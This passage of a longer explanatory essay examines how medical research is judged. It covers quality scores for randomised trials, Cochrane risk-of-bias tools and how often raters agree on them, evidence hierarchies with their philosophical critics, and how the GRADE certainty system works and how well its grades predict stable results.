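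Lundh and Gøtzsche, in *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias*, describe a trial with no allocation concealment, no blinding, many dropouts, and an analysis that leaves out patients who did not follow the protocol. It still gets three points on the scale, which reviewers commonly accept as adequate, if the investigators generated the random sequence properly and described the dropouts. A surgical trial that counts deaths can also get no more than three points when blinding is impossible, as it often is, even though blinding hardly matters for that outcome.

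In a letter to a transplantation journal, *The (lack of) quality in assessing the quality of transplantation trials* (2009), Berger complained that even fatally flawed trials could score five out of five on the Jadad scale. Jadad replied in *The merits of measuring the quality of clinical trials* (2009) that he agreed with most of Berger's letter. He observed that the scale had become a staple of systematic reviews despite its narrow scope, and doubted whether assessing trial quality was necessary, or even possible.

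### How weights can reverse a ranking

Nearly all of these scales have the same form as the used-car score:

*Q* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Each *x* is 1 if the trial has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. Suppose a scale covers allocation concealment, blinding of outcome assessment, and reporting of withdrawals. Trial A conceals allocation, Trial B blinds the outcome assessment, and both report withdrawals.

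| Weights for concealment, blinding, withdrawals | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both trials report withdrawals, so that item cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving *Q*(A) − *Q*(B) = *w*(concealment) − *w*(blinding). The ranking therefore depends entirely on whether the scale's designer thought concealment or blinding more important. If the reviewer requires three points for high quality, only A qualifies under the first scale, only B under the second, and neither under the third.

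### The heparin study

Jüni led a 1999 study that showed how much this matters with real trials. The researchers took a published meta-analysis of 17 trials that compared low-molecular-weight heparin, then a newer form of an anti-clotting drug, with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. They scored every trial on 25 scales, used each scale to divide the trials into high and low quality, and pooled the two groups separately. For each group, they calculated the relative risk of deep vein thrombosis, which is the risk on the newer drug divided by the risk on the standard one, so a figure below 1 favours the newer drug.

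Depending on the scale, the relative risk in the high-quality trials ranged from 0.63 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90) to 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21). In the low-quality trials it ranged from 0.52 (0.24 to 1.09) to 1.13 (0.70 to 1.82). The newer drug looked better than the old one only in the low-quality trials on six scales, and only in the high-quality trials on seven. The remaining twelve scales gave similar results for both groups of trials.

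A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could thus have recommended the newer drug or rejected it, depending on which scale they used. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Splitting seventeen trials leaves two small groups, and moving a few trials between them can make a result gain or lose statistical significance without changing it much. The two extreme estimates for the high-quality trials have overlapping confidence intervals. But a reviewer would normally have used one scale and never seen the results from the other 24.

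The researchers also found no significant relation between the trials' total scores and their results. They then tested three features separately. Concealment and the handling of withdrawals were not significantly associated with the results, but open outcome assessment was. Trials in which the assessors knew who had received which drug exaggerated the treatment benefit by 35 percent on average. This is plausible, because finding a clot on a scan can take judgement, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval runs from 1 to 57 percent, and the *p*-value of 0.046 would not be significant after a correction for testing three features.

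Assendelft, Koes and colleagues, whose list was one of the 25 scales, objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* (2000) that the study had used the 1991 version, although they had since improved it for the Back Review Group of Cochrane, the largest producer of systematic reviews. Their complaint about the choice of scales is fair, but newer items do not settle how much each should count. Lundh and Gøtzsche later examined the Back Group's scale, which gave eleven items a point each and accepted any trial that scored at least six. A trial with neither concealment nor blinding could still pass, because the timing of outcome assessment counted as much as concealment.

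### Why no fixed set of weights will do

Jüni and colleagues concluded that reviewers should examine the important features one by one, so that their effects can't cancel out in a total score. They list three reasons why a total might show no relation to the results: the features may all be irrelevant, one may matter but carry too little weight for its effect to show, or two may matter but have opposite effects.

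But single features have problems too. Balk and colleagues tested 24 of them in *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002), using 276 trials from 26 meta-analyses in cardiovascular disease, infectious disease, paediatrics and surgery. They chose meta-analyses whose trials disagreed significantly, so there were differences to explain. For each feature, they divided the pooled result of the trials with it by that of the trials without it. The ratios ran from 0.83 to 1.26, where 1 means no difference, and none was statistically significant. Within individual medical areas they found seven significant associations, but not all in the same direction. If they tested every feature in all four areas, chance alone would have produced about five.

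Larger collections of trials do show effects, but estimates of their size have kept changing. Researchers measure the effect with a ratio of odds ratios. A value of 0.70 means that the odds ratios in flawed trials are on average 30 percent lower, which makes the treatment look better than it is. For poor or unclear concealment, Jüni and colleagues combined four studies in 2001 and got 0.70. Sterne, in *Investigating and dealing with bias in randomised trials and meta-analyses*, combined six studies, including that of Balk and colleagues, and got 0.79. Mickenautsch, Rupf and Yengopal (2023), in *The composite quality score*, cite a still later review that got 0.90. Judged by the later estimates, a score that weighted concealment using the best evidence of 2001 would have given it too much weight.

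The effect also depends on what the trial measures. Sterne gives these ratios, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Flaw | Deaths from any cause | Subjectively assessed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or unclear concealment | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.15) | 0.69 (0.59 to 0.82) |
| Poor or unclear blinding | 1.04 (0.95 to 1.14) | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) |

Neither flaw makes a detectable difference on average when the outcome is death, but both matter a good deal when somebody has to judge whether the patient is better. A scale that awards the same points in both kinds of trial must therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

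### Greenland's case against quality scores

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland had attacked quality scoring in 1994. In a passage that Sterne quotes, he called it perhaps "the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity". He objected that a score mixes facts about a trial, such as whether a computer generated its random sequence, with arbitrary judgements about how many points each fact deserves. Once someone has added up the points, a reader cannot separate the facts from the judgements, and the total hides the differences between trials that might explain their conflicting results.

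Choosing which features of a trial to examine is also a judgement. But when a review reports that it examined concealment and blinding, and what it found on each, a reader can disagree with that choice and redo the analysis. This is harder when the review gives only a score of 3.

Greenland and Keith O'Rourke added a statistical argument in 2001. They argued that quality probably has many dimensions, which differ from one application to another and may not add up. For example, Jüni and colleagues thought that a properly random sequence is probably worth nothing if the people enrolling patients can see it. A score should therefore count a point for the sequence only when the trial also conceals it, which a simple sum cannot do.

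Greenland and O'Rourke objected above all to using quality scores as weights in a meta-analysis. An ordinary meta-analysis weights each trial by its precision, and some reviewers multiplied this weight by the quality score. A trial that scores 40 out of 100 then counts as much as a trial with half the information that scores 80. The flawed trial still contributes to the average, so its bias affects the result less but does not go away. Greenland and O'Rourke argued that such weighting could be justified only if it reduced random error enough to outweigh the bias.

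Suppose that a drug really prevents 20 clots per 1,000 patients. A sound trial finds 20 on average, a flawed trial of the same size finds 40, and their quality scores are 80 and 40. Pooling them equally gives 30 on average, and weighting them by quality gives (2 × 20 + 1 × 40) / 3 = 26.7. Using only the sound trial gives 20, but with fewer patients and so more random error. A standard way to compare the three is the average squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance:

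| Method | Bias | Squared error, large trials (standard error 5) | Squared error, small trials (standard error 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 113 | 213 |
| Quality weights | 6.7 | 58 | 169 |
| Sound trial only | 0 | 25 | 225 |

Excluding the flawed trial works best when the trials are large, but weighting by quality works better when they are small. Greenland and O'Rourke's condition can therefore be met, but the reviewer would need to know roughly how biased the flawed trial is, and can't learn that from a score of 40.

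They preferred to estimate from the data how results vary with each feature. This needs more trials than most reviews have, and Sterne saw little hope of correcting for quality using only the trials in a single meta-analysis. He proposed estimating the bias from large collections of earlier trials, then subtracting the average bias from each flawed trial's result and giving the trial less weight because its own bias is uncertain. In a review of clozapine for schizophrenia, 16 of the 21 trials had poor or unclear concealment, and this method cut their share of the total weight from 81 to 37 percent. With Sterne's figures, even an infinitely large trial of that kind would leave the odds ratio uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. Like a quality score, the method discounts flawed trials, but it bases the discount on measured bias instead of a committee's points. It still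 depends on old trials being a good guide to new ones, and Sterne's figures come from the early collection of 250 trials, in which poor concealment mattered more than in some later collections.

### Doi's defence of quality weights

The main defender of quality weights is the epidemiologist Suhail Doi, whose method first appeared in *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis* (2008). When trials disagree more than chance would explain, the usual random-effects model makes their weights more equal, whether the trials are good or bad. Doi thought it better to use what reviewers know about the trials' methods. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* gives the weight of a trial approximately as

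weight = *Q* / *v* + *γ*

where *Q* is the trial's quality score, *v* is the variance of its result, and *γ* is an adjustment that prevents negative weights.

Doi answers Greenland's argument in *Evidence synthesis for medical decision making*. He says earlier critics assumed that a quality score should reflect the size and direction of a trial's bias. He holds that no score can do this and that none needs to, because the score is used only to shift weight from worse trials to better ones.

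Doi is right that a score can be useful without measuring bias exactly. In the example above, scores of 80 and 40 helped with the small trials, although neither was a precise measurement, because the sounder trial had the higher score. If scores are unrelated to bias, using them to shift weight between trials removes no bias on average and usually adds random error. Doi's argument therefore depends on high-scoring trials being closer to the truth, at least on average. The heparin study found no sign of this in the total scores, but with only 17 trials it could easily have missed a modest relation.

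In *Stratification by quality-induced selection bias in a meta-analysis of clinical trials*, Stone, Gurunathan, Doi and colleagues re-analysed the 25 scales from the heparin study. They attributed the conflicting results to splitting trials into high and low quality. Trials with large effects and trials with low precision both tend to score badly. They argue that this creates a false association between effect and precision within each group, which distorts the pooled result. They report consistent results across the scales with a method that keeps every trial.

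This is a good argument against splitting trials by total score. On such a scale, a large unblinded trial may pass because of its size, and a small trial may pass because it is blinded. The unblinded trials that pass will then tend to be large, and large trials dominate the average. The argument is weaker against a reviewer who keeps only trials that are sound on every important point, since a strength on one point can't offset a flaw on another. Consistency across scales doesn't show that the method is right, because a method that changes the weights only a little will give similar answers whatever scale it uses.

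*Comparison of bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis* (Stone, Glass and colleagues, 2019) compared quality weighting with splitting, regression, expert opinion and bias estimates from earlier trials. All the methods made similar adjustments on two published examples. The researchers, who included Doi, favoured quality weighting because it was easy to apply and had fewer limitations. The results suggest that the choice of method will sometimes make little difference, but two examples cannot show which method is most accurate.

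### What Cochrane does instead

Cochrane's handbook advised against quality scores, but its reviewers were slow to comply. Lundh and Gøtzsche cite a count of 809 Cochrane reviews from 1995 to 2002, in which 36 percent used quality scales. In 2007, nine of the 50 Cochrane groups that reviewed treatments still recommended such scales to authors. Only two of those nine told authors to consider allocation concealment, compared with all 41 of the other groups.

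By then Cochrane was building a replacement. In *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, Higgins, Altman and colleagues describe how 16 statisticians, epidemiologists and review authors met for three days in May 2005 to design it. Reviewers rate the risk from each source of bias, or domain, as low, high or unclear, and they do not add the ratings up. The domains are generation of the random sequence, allocation concealment, blinding, missing outcome data, selective reporting of results, and anything else of concern.

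The second version, RoB 2, has five domains and 22 questions to guide the reviewer. It produces an overall judgement, but a trial counts as low risk only if it is low risk in all five domains, so a strength in one cannot make up for a weakness in another. Review authors can then use these judgements in GRADE, a system for rating the whole body of evidence.

Domain judgements keep the information that a total throws away, but raters often disagree about them. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

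κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review* reports a kappa of 0.41 for overall risk when raters used the original tool in a review of asthma drugs. They agreed most on the random sequence (0.86), which they could mostly assess by finding a fact in the text. They agreed least on selective reporting (0.40), because they had to judge whether something had been left out.

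Agreement can be much worse when the raters belong to different teams. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane authors' ratings of 108 physical therapy trials with those of an outside panel. Overall kappa was 0.02, meaning the two sides agreed barely more often than the 39 percent or so expected by chance, given how often each used each label. They
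disagreed mainly over poorly described trials. The outside panel rated 45 trials "unclear" that the Cochrane authors had rated "high" risk, a difference as much about how to rate missing information as about the trials themselves.

Another comparison, *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*, looked at trials that two reviews had rated. Kappa was 0.82 for concealment but −0.04 for the blinding of patients and therapists. The second figure may understate agreement, because few trials of physical therapy can blind the therapist, and when nearly every trial gets the same rating, kappa can be close to zero even though the raters mostly agree.

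RoB 2 has not solved the problem. Mickenautsch and colleagues cite one study in which its overall kappa was 0.16 and another in which it reached only 0.42 after 40 hours of training and practice over three months. They also cite a review of the evidence that supported only five of the tool's 22 questions. They are promoting a rival tool, but the figures come from other researchers' work.

An alternative is a new composite score that multiplies its criteria instead of adding them. It gives a trial 1 or 0 on each of four criteria: the report mentions randomisation, someone independent carried out the allocation, the trial was double blind, and every group had at least 100 patients. A single 0 makes the whole score 0. Raters without special training agreed almost perfectly, but agreement is easier when nearly every trial fails. An earlier version of the score rated 99.7 percent of 683 dental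 trials as high risk.

Mickenautsch and colleagues acknowledge that a trial can meet all four criteria and still be flawed. They give the example of a trial of a children's toothpaste that was described as randomised. Closer reading showed that children with odd identity numbers got the new toothpaste and those with even numbers got the control, so the staff could have foreseen every assignment. Mickenautsch and colleagues therefore use the score only to reject trials, and recommend that someone closely read the ones that pass.

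### Summary scores in recent reviews

Outside Cochrane, scores were once the normal way to assess trial quality. Jüni and colleagues cite a survey of 204 reviews in medical journals, of which 78 assessed trial quality and 52 of those used a scale. The survey is too old to show how common scores are in reviews from 2025 and 2026, but some reviews still use them. *Efficacy and Safety of Adding Ribavirin to Sofosbuvir-Based Direct-Acting Antivirals*, an April 2025 review on hepatitis C, pooled its studies with Doi's quality weights. So did *Risk factors for stoma outlet obstruction*, an October 2025 review of a surgical complication.

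Some teams have chosen to stop reporting total scores. *The Evidence Project risk of bias tool* explains why one group did so after publishing them in several reviews. The totals implied that a study scoring 6 was twice as good as one scoring 3, which nobody had shown, and some items depended on others. For example, a study that did not follow the same people over time could not earn the point for keeping in touch with them.

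Other reviewers design their own scales. *A systematic review and meta-analysis, investigating dose and time of fluvoxamine treatment*, a 2024 review of an antidepressant as a treatment for COVID-19, extended Jadad's scale to twelve questions. Each "yes" added a point, each "no" subtracted one, and any study with a positive total qualified for the meta-analysis. One question was whether the results had been published. A study with neither randomisation nor blinding loses two points and scores nothing on the question about how it was randomised, but it can earn nine points on the rest, for a total of 7, which would easily qualify it.

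## Evidence hierarchies and the GRADE system

Quality scores compare randomised trials with one another. Doctors also have to weigh trials against studies without randomisation, and since the late 1970s many have done so with an evidence hierarchy, which ranks kinds of study by how far to trust their results. Versions differ, but a typical one runs like this, from the top:

1. Systematic reviews and meta-analyses of randomised trials
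2. Single randomised trials
3. Cohort studies, which follow people who did and did not get a treatment to see what happens to them
4. Case-control studies, which start with people who have and have not had an outcome, such as a stroke, and look back at who got the treatment
5. Case series, which describe treated patients without a comparison group
6. Expert opinion

Cohort and case-control studies are observational, so the researchers record who gets the treatment but do not decide who gets it. A strict hierarchy amounts to a composite score that gives all the weight to the study's design.

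### Why randomised trials went to the top

In 1979, the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination published one of the first evidence hierarchies. It was deciding what doctors should offer at routine check-ups and wanted to show how good the evidence was for each recommendation. It ranked evidence from a proper randomised trial highest and the opinions of respected authorities lowest.

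Until then, expert opinion had often determined treatment, sometimes badly. In 1992 Elliott Antman and colleagues compared what textbooks and review articles recommended for heart attacks with the pooled results of the trials then available. The experts were often late to recommend treatments that worked, and some kept recommending treatments that did not reduce deaths or might do harm. A hierarchy gave a junior doctor grounds for disagreeing with a professor and a quick way to sort papers.

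Evidence hierarchies ranked randomised trials first because, without randomisation, patients who get a treatment usually differ from those who don't. If healthier people are more likely to take a drug, the people who take it will do better on average than those who don't, even if the drug does nothing. Researchers call this confounding, and they can adjust only for differences they have measured.

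Hormone therapy after the menopause is the standard warning about observational evidence. By 1991 observational studies suggested that women who took oestrogen had roughly half the usual risk of coronary heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then randomised more than 16,000 women to a combined hormone pill or a placebo, and in 2002 it reported 29 percent more coronary disease among those on hormones. Confounding may not explain the whole reversal. Miguel Hernán and colleagues later re-analysed one of the largest observational studies as if it had been a trial, comparing women who started hormones with women who did not. Most of the conflict disappeared once they allowed for how long after the menopause the women had started and how long the researchers had followed them. Part of the original error therefore came from how researchers had set up the comparison.

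### Worrall on what randomisation guarantees

The philosopher John Worrall argued in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002) that randomisation cannot guarantee that the two groups in any single trial are alike in every respect. He was responding to enthusiasts, who sometimes claim that it balances even the factors nobody knows about. Suppose twenty independent factors affect recovery, and each has a 5 percent chance of being badly unbalanced. The chance that at least one is badly unbalanced is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and it rises towards certainty as the number of factors grows.

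The arithmetic is right, but it weakens the case for randomised trials less than it appears to. The statistician Stephen Senn argued in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2013) that a trial does not need every factor to balance. Its result depends on the combined effect of all the factors on the outcome, which the variation among patients within each group already reflects. Suppose that patients' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that each group has 200 patients. Chance differences between the groups' average scores, from all causes together, then have a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/200), or one point, whether there are twenty factors or twenty thousand. The confidence interval allows for this error, and both shrink as the trial grows. Confounding in an observational study does not shrink as the study grows, so a very large study can give a precise but wrong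 answer.

Worrall accepted that randomisation stops doctors from steering patients into one group, but thought that other methods could also prevent this. One of his examples was ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Doctors believed that about 80 percent of such babies died on conventional treatment, and most of those on ECMO lived. Worrall thought this evidence strong enough to make further randomised trials unethical.

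The later trials support both sides. In a British trial published in 1996, 30 of 93 babies referred for ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 on conventional treatment. ECMO did save lives, as Worrall held. But 41 percent of the babies on conventional treatment survived, about twice the rate the old figures implied, so a comparison with those figures would have exaggerated the benefit.

### Cartwright on carrying a result elsewhere

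In *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepted that a well-run trial can show that a treatment worked in the people who took part. But she argued that this doesn't show it will work elsewhere, because treatments usually need other conditions to be in place.

Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie illustrated this in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) with class sizes. A randomised trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that young children learned more in smaller classes. In 1996 California cut class sizes across the state. It had to find thousands of extra teachers and classrooms quickly, and many of the new teachers lacked full qualifications. Evaluators could not find a clear gain. The Tennessee result could be correct and still be a poor guide to what would happen in California.

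This is a good argument against reading a study's rank as the probability that a treatment will work in a particular place. It is weaker as an argument against ranking trials above observational studies, because a cohort study from Tennessee would have had the same problem. However, observational studies often include the older and sicker patients whom trials leave out, which can make their results easier to apply.

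To estimate how much a treatment will benefit their own patients, doctors usually multiply the relative risk from the trials by the risk their patients already face. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, point out that halving a risk can mean going from 2 percent to 1 percent or from 40 percent to 20 percent. The calculation works only if the relative risk is the same for the doctors' patients as for those in the trials, and randomisation alone cannot establish that.

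### Stegenga's objection and Howick's defence

In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued that medicine should give up evidence hierarchies altogether, including the most sophisticated ones, because evidence varies in many ways and cannot be ranked by just one of them.

Suppose a randomised trial of 60 patients kept its assignments in envelopes that staff could open, and lost a third of its patients before the end. A cohort study of the same drug followed 50,000 patients, adjusted carefully for their health, and found that treated patients died at a fifth of the usual rate. The trial is better on one feature, but the cohort study is better on several others. To rank the two, we must again decide how much weight to give each feature. A defender of the hierarchy can answer that it applies only when other things are equal, but then it will rarely settle a real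 dispute.

Cochrane's own guidance is now partly in line with Stegenga's view. For reviews that include non-randomised studies, *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects* (Reeves, Deeks and colleagues, 2024) recommends looking at specific features of a study's design, such as which parts the researchers planned in advance, rather than labels such as "cohort".

Jeremy Howick, in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), defended a hierarchy with exceptions. He observed that some of the most effective treatments have never been tested in a randomised trial, so counting only randomised trials as evidence would be absurd. He proposed that a comparison gives good evidence when the effect is larger than the combined effect of all plausible confounders. Randomised trials usually meet this condition more easily because they have fewer confounders, but an observational study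 can meet it if the effect is big enough.

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but some critics suggested that a hidden trait caused both the smoking and the cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues proved that such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole difference in risk. Nobody could name a plausible candidate. With a relative risk of 1.3, the trait would need to be only 1.3 times as common, and many plausible traits could meet that condition.

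Stegenga's argument defeats the strict hierarchy but not Howick's, which ranks evidence by the size of the effect as well as the study design. But Howick's approach requires someone to judge which confounders are plausible and how strong they are, a judgment that a plain ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How GRADE works

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the most widely used system for rating medical evidence, is an attempt to turn such judgements into a procedure. It dates from 2004. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) report in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* that its designers began work after an appraisal of 106 earlier systems found none that could separate good evidence from bad. More than 110 organisations have since endorsed GRADE.

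Reviewers use GRADE to rate the whole body of evidence on one outcome, so the evidence on a drug may have one grade for deaths and another for pain. The starting grade depends on the study design: randomised trials start at "high" and observational studies two levels lower, at "low", because adjustment may not remove all the confounding.

Reviewers then look for five reasons to rate the evidence down, usually by one level each and sometimes by two:

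- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as poor concealment or missing patients.
- **Inconsistency:** results that differ between studies without a good explanation.
- **Indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question, such as tumour growth when the patient wants to know about survival.
- **Imprecision:** a confidence interval too wide to settle the question.
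- **Publication bias:** signs that researchers or companies have left unwelcome results unpublished.

Publication bias can be severe. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 trials it did not judge positive, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive.

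GRADE can also raise the rating of observational evidence when the effect is large. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise it by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it by two. The reasoning, which comes from Cornfield, is that few confounders are strong enough to produce effects of that size. For example, infants who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs (95 percent confidence interval 2.98 to 6.68). That raises the evidence from low to moderate, but 4.46 is slightly below the threshold of 5 for a second level.

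An effect that grows with the dose can also raise the grade, though this can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Smoking turned out to explain the pattern, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

The procedure ends in one of four levels, which Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides, defines by how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate:

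- **High:** very likely close.
- **Moderate:** probably close, but possibly substantially different.
- **Low:** it may be substantially different.
- **Very low:** it is likely to be substantially different.

If high counts as 4 and very low as 1, the whole procedure is a sum:

final level = starting level − levels taken off + levels added

GRADE is therefore a composite score, and most of its deductions have equal weight. But it avoids one fault of the hamlet grades in Vietnam, where a good school could make up for the presence of guerrillas. Guyatt and colleagues let reviewers raise the rating of observational evidence only if the reviewers have found no reason to lower it, so a large effect cannot make up for a badly run study.

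The sum also depends on judgements made earlier. Before rating a body of evidence, reviewers must sort its studies into low and high risk of bias, and they use different thresholds. One team called a trial high risk if it failed on a single item. A team studying red meat required two failures out of seven items, and a team studying antipsychotics and fractures required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues would accept a threshold of one or two failures but consider three questionable. They can't offer a firmer rule because calibrating the threshold would require knowing how often a risk of bias produces actual bias, and they write that "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

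GRADE also departs from the old hierarchy in a few places. Under GRADE, a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy provides high-certainty evidence that the procedure perforates the bowel in about 0.85 cases per 1,000. A strict hierarchy would place that study near the bottom because it had no comparison group. The study doesn't need one, since hardly anyone suffers a perforated bowel in a given month without having had a colonoscopy.

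### Steroids for pneumonia, and the change to thresholds

Reviewers pooled randomised trials of corticosteroids for patients who had caught pneumonia outside hospital. The drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 52. The evidence starts at high because it comes from randomised trials. Suppose that the reviewers find no problem with bias, inconsistency, indirectness or publication. Only imprecision remains, and there the answer depends on what they want to be certain of:

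| Claim | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Steroids prevent some deaths | No (6 is above 0) | High |
| Steroids prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000 | No (6 is above 5) | High |
| Steroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 | Yes (6 is below 10) | Moderate |

The data are the same in each row, but the grade changes because the reviewers chose a different minimal important difference, the smallest benefit that patients would care about. Guyatt and colleagues want this choice to reflect patients' values, but they acknowledge that evidence about those values is usually limited.

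A review of the same treatment also looked at time in hospital, using trials that differed in their risk of bias. In three trials with a low risk and a total of 1,288 patients, steroids shortened the stay by one day on average. In six trials with a high risk and a total of 359 patients, the stay was 4.4 days shorter. The reviewers used only the three better trials and did not rate the evidence down for risk of bias. Weighting all nine trials by quality would have kept part of the exaggeration from the weaker ones. If the two sets of trials had agreed, the reviewers would have kept all nine under GRADE's rules, because the flaws would probably have had little effect on the results.

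Thresholds have become central to recent versions of GRADE. A new GRADE Book, online since 2024, is replacing the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*, according to a notice in the Handbook. Cochrane's GRADE methods group (2025) describes the new book as the official source, with major changes based on decision thresholds. Earlier guidance sorted thresholds by how much of the clinical context they took into account. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (2025) drops these categories because they confused users, and reviewers now only state the threshold they have chosen.

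Core GRADE, the source of the steroid example, is a separate, simplified version of GRADE. Guyatt and other GRADE methodologists published it in seven *BMJ* articles in 2025 because the guidance had grown complicated and was scattered over many journals. The GRADE working group has not formally endorsed it. Core GRADE leaves out the thresholds for moderate and large effects, which users had found difficult. It also drops one of the older reasons for rating up evidence, that the likely confounding would have worked against the observed effect.

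The change to thresholds makes GRADE more exact, since "high certainty" now refers to a definite claim, but it also makes the label less informative on its own. A reader who learns only that the evidence on steroids is "moderate" cannot tell whether the doubt is about saving any lives or about saving at least ten per 1,000.

### Do raters agree?

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) ran the most favourable test of agreement. The raters were ten students of health research methods and fifteen members of the GRADE working group. After two training exercises, each rater judged the evidence on sixteen outcomes, first by overall impression and then by GRADE. The table gives their coefficients of agreement.

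| Raters | By impression | By GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Working group members | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The experts agreed no better than the students when both relied on impressions, which is a good argument for having some procedure. But the raters used GRADE on their second look at the same evidence, which may explain some of the improvement. GRADE's fixed starting levels would also produce some agreement by themselves if the sixteen outcomes included both trials and observational studies.

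Other tests have found less agreement between raters. In GRADE's first pilot study, *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (2005), seventeen judges graded twelve sets of evidence, and kappa ranged from 0 to 0.82 depending on the outcome. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), two reviewers graded the evidence in three large reviews, and their agreement was poor to moderate. Trained raters probably agree moderately well on average, with wide variation from one question to the next.

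### Do high grades predict stable results?

To test GRADE's validity, researchers have checked whether highly graded results hold up when new studies come in.

In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane authors had graded high. They cut each one back to its earliest studies, such as the first four or six, producing 160 smaller bodies of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded these using an American version of GRADE, without seeing the final results. The researchers checked whether each early estimate matched the final one in statistical significance and approximate size.

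Of the 17 early results graded high, 71 to 76 percent proved stable, depending on how the researchers defined "similar". In an earlier survey, people who produce and use reviews expected at least 86 percent of such results to be stable. The shortfall may be due to chance, since 71 percent of 17 is only 12 results, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 90 percent.

Expectations were less accurate for the bottom grade. People expected at most a third of its results to remain stable, but 54 percent did, even on the strictest definition of stability. Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated a C index, the probability that a stable result had a higher grade than an unstable one, with ties counting as half. It was between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

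This test was biased against low grades because it included only bodies of evidence that eventually reached a high grade. It left out questions on which the evidence stayed weak, where a low grade would most often prove justified. The conclusion that many low grades are too strict may therefore not hold for medicine in general.

Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), avoided this problem by following 150 Cochrane reviews that their authors later updated with new data. They recorded how often the main result kept its direction and its statistical significance:

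| First grade | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 (93 percent) |
| Moderate | 45 | 34 (76 percent) |
| Low | 48 | 31 (65 percent) |
| Very low | 28 | 21 (75 percent) |

Results graded high did well here, but the other three grades were hard to tell apart, and results graded very low were about as stable as those graded moderate. That is hard to reconcile with GRADE's definition of very low certainty, which says the true effect is "likely to be substantially different" from the estimate.

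Both studies use stability as an imperfect proxy for truth. An updated review still contains the old trials, so the old and new results will tend to agree. If every trial of a drug has the same flaw, new trials will reproduce the error. And a result based on many patients will barely change when a few more are added, so high grades predict stability partly because they reflect how much data there already was.

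The earlier study by Djulbegovic and colleagues found that the odds of an upgrade for evidence graded low or very low were about twice the odds of a downgrade for evidence graded moderate or high, but the size of the estimated effect did not shift systematically in either case. They took this as a sign that current methods of appraisal urgently need refining. The finding is weaker evidence against GRADE than their conclusion suggests, because a low grade means that an estimate may be wrong in either direction, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out on average.

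### Observational and randomised results compared

The two-level gap between the starting points for randomised trials and observational studies affects GRADE's results more than anything else, and it should reflect how far observational studies go wrong. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) gathered 47 reviews that had compared the two designs on the same questions. Thirty-four supplied data for the main analysis, covering 2,138 randomised trials and 2,785 observational studies. For each review, the researchers divided the effect in the trials by the effect in the observational studies, so a ratio of 1 means the two agree. The pooled ratio was 1.08 (95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15).

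An average ratio near 1 is compatible with large errors in individual comparisons, so it doesn't show that the two-level gap is prejudice. If observational studies overstate one ratio by half and understate another by a third, the errors cancel (1.5 × ⅔ = 1), but both answers are wrong. Toews and colleagues could compare the direction of the effect in 28 reviews, and in ten of them the two designs probably pointed in opposite directions. Some of this disagreement is chance, because the confidence intervals overlapped in every pair. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, a 2021 comparison limited to drugs, also found no significant difference on average but substantial variation from study to study.

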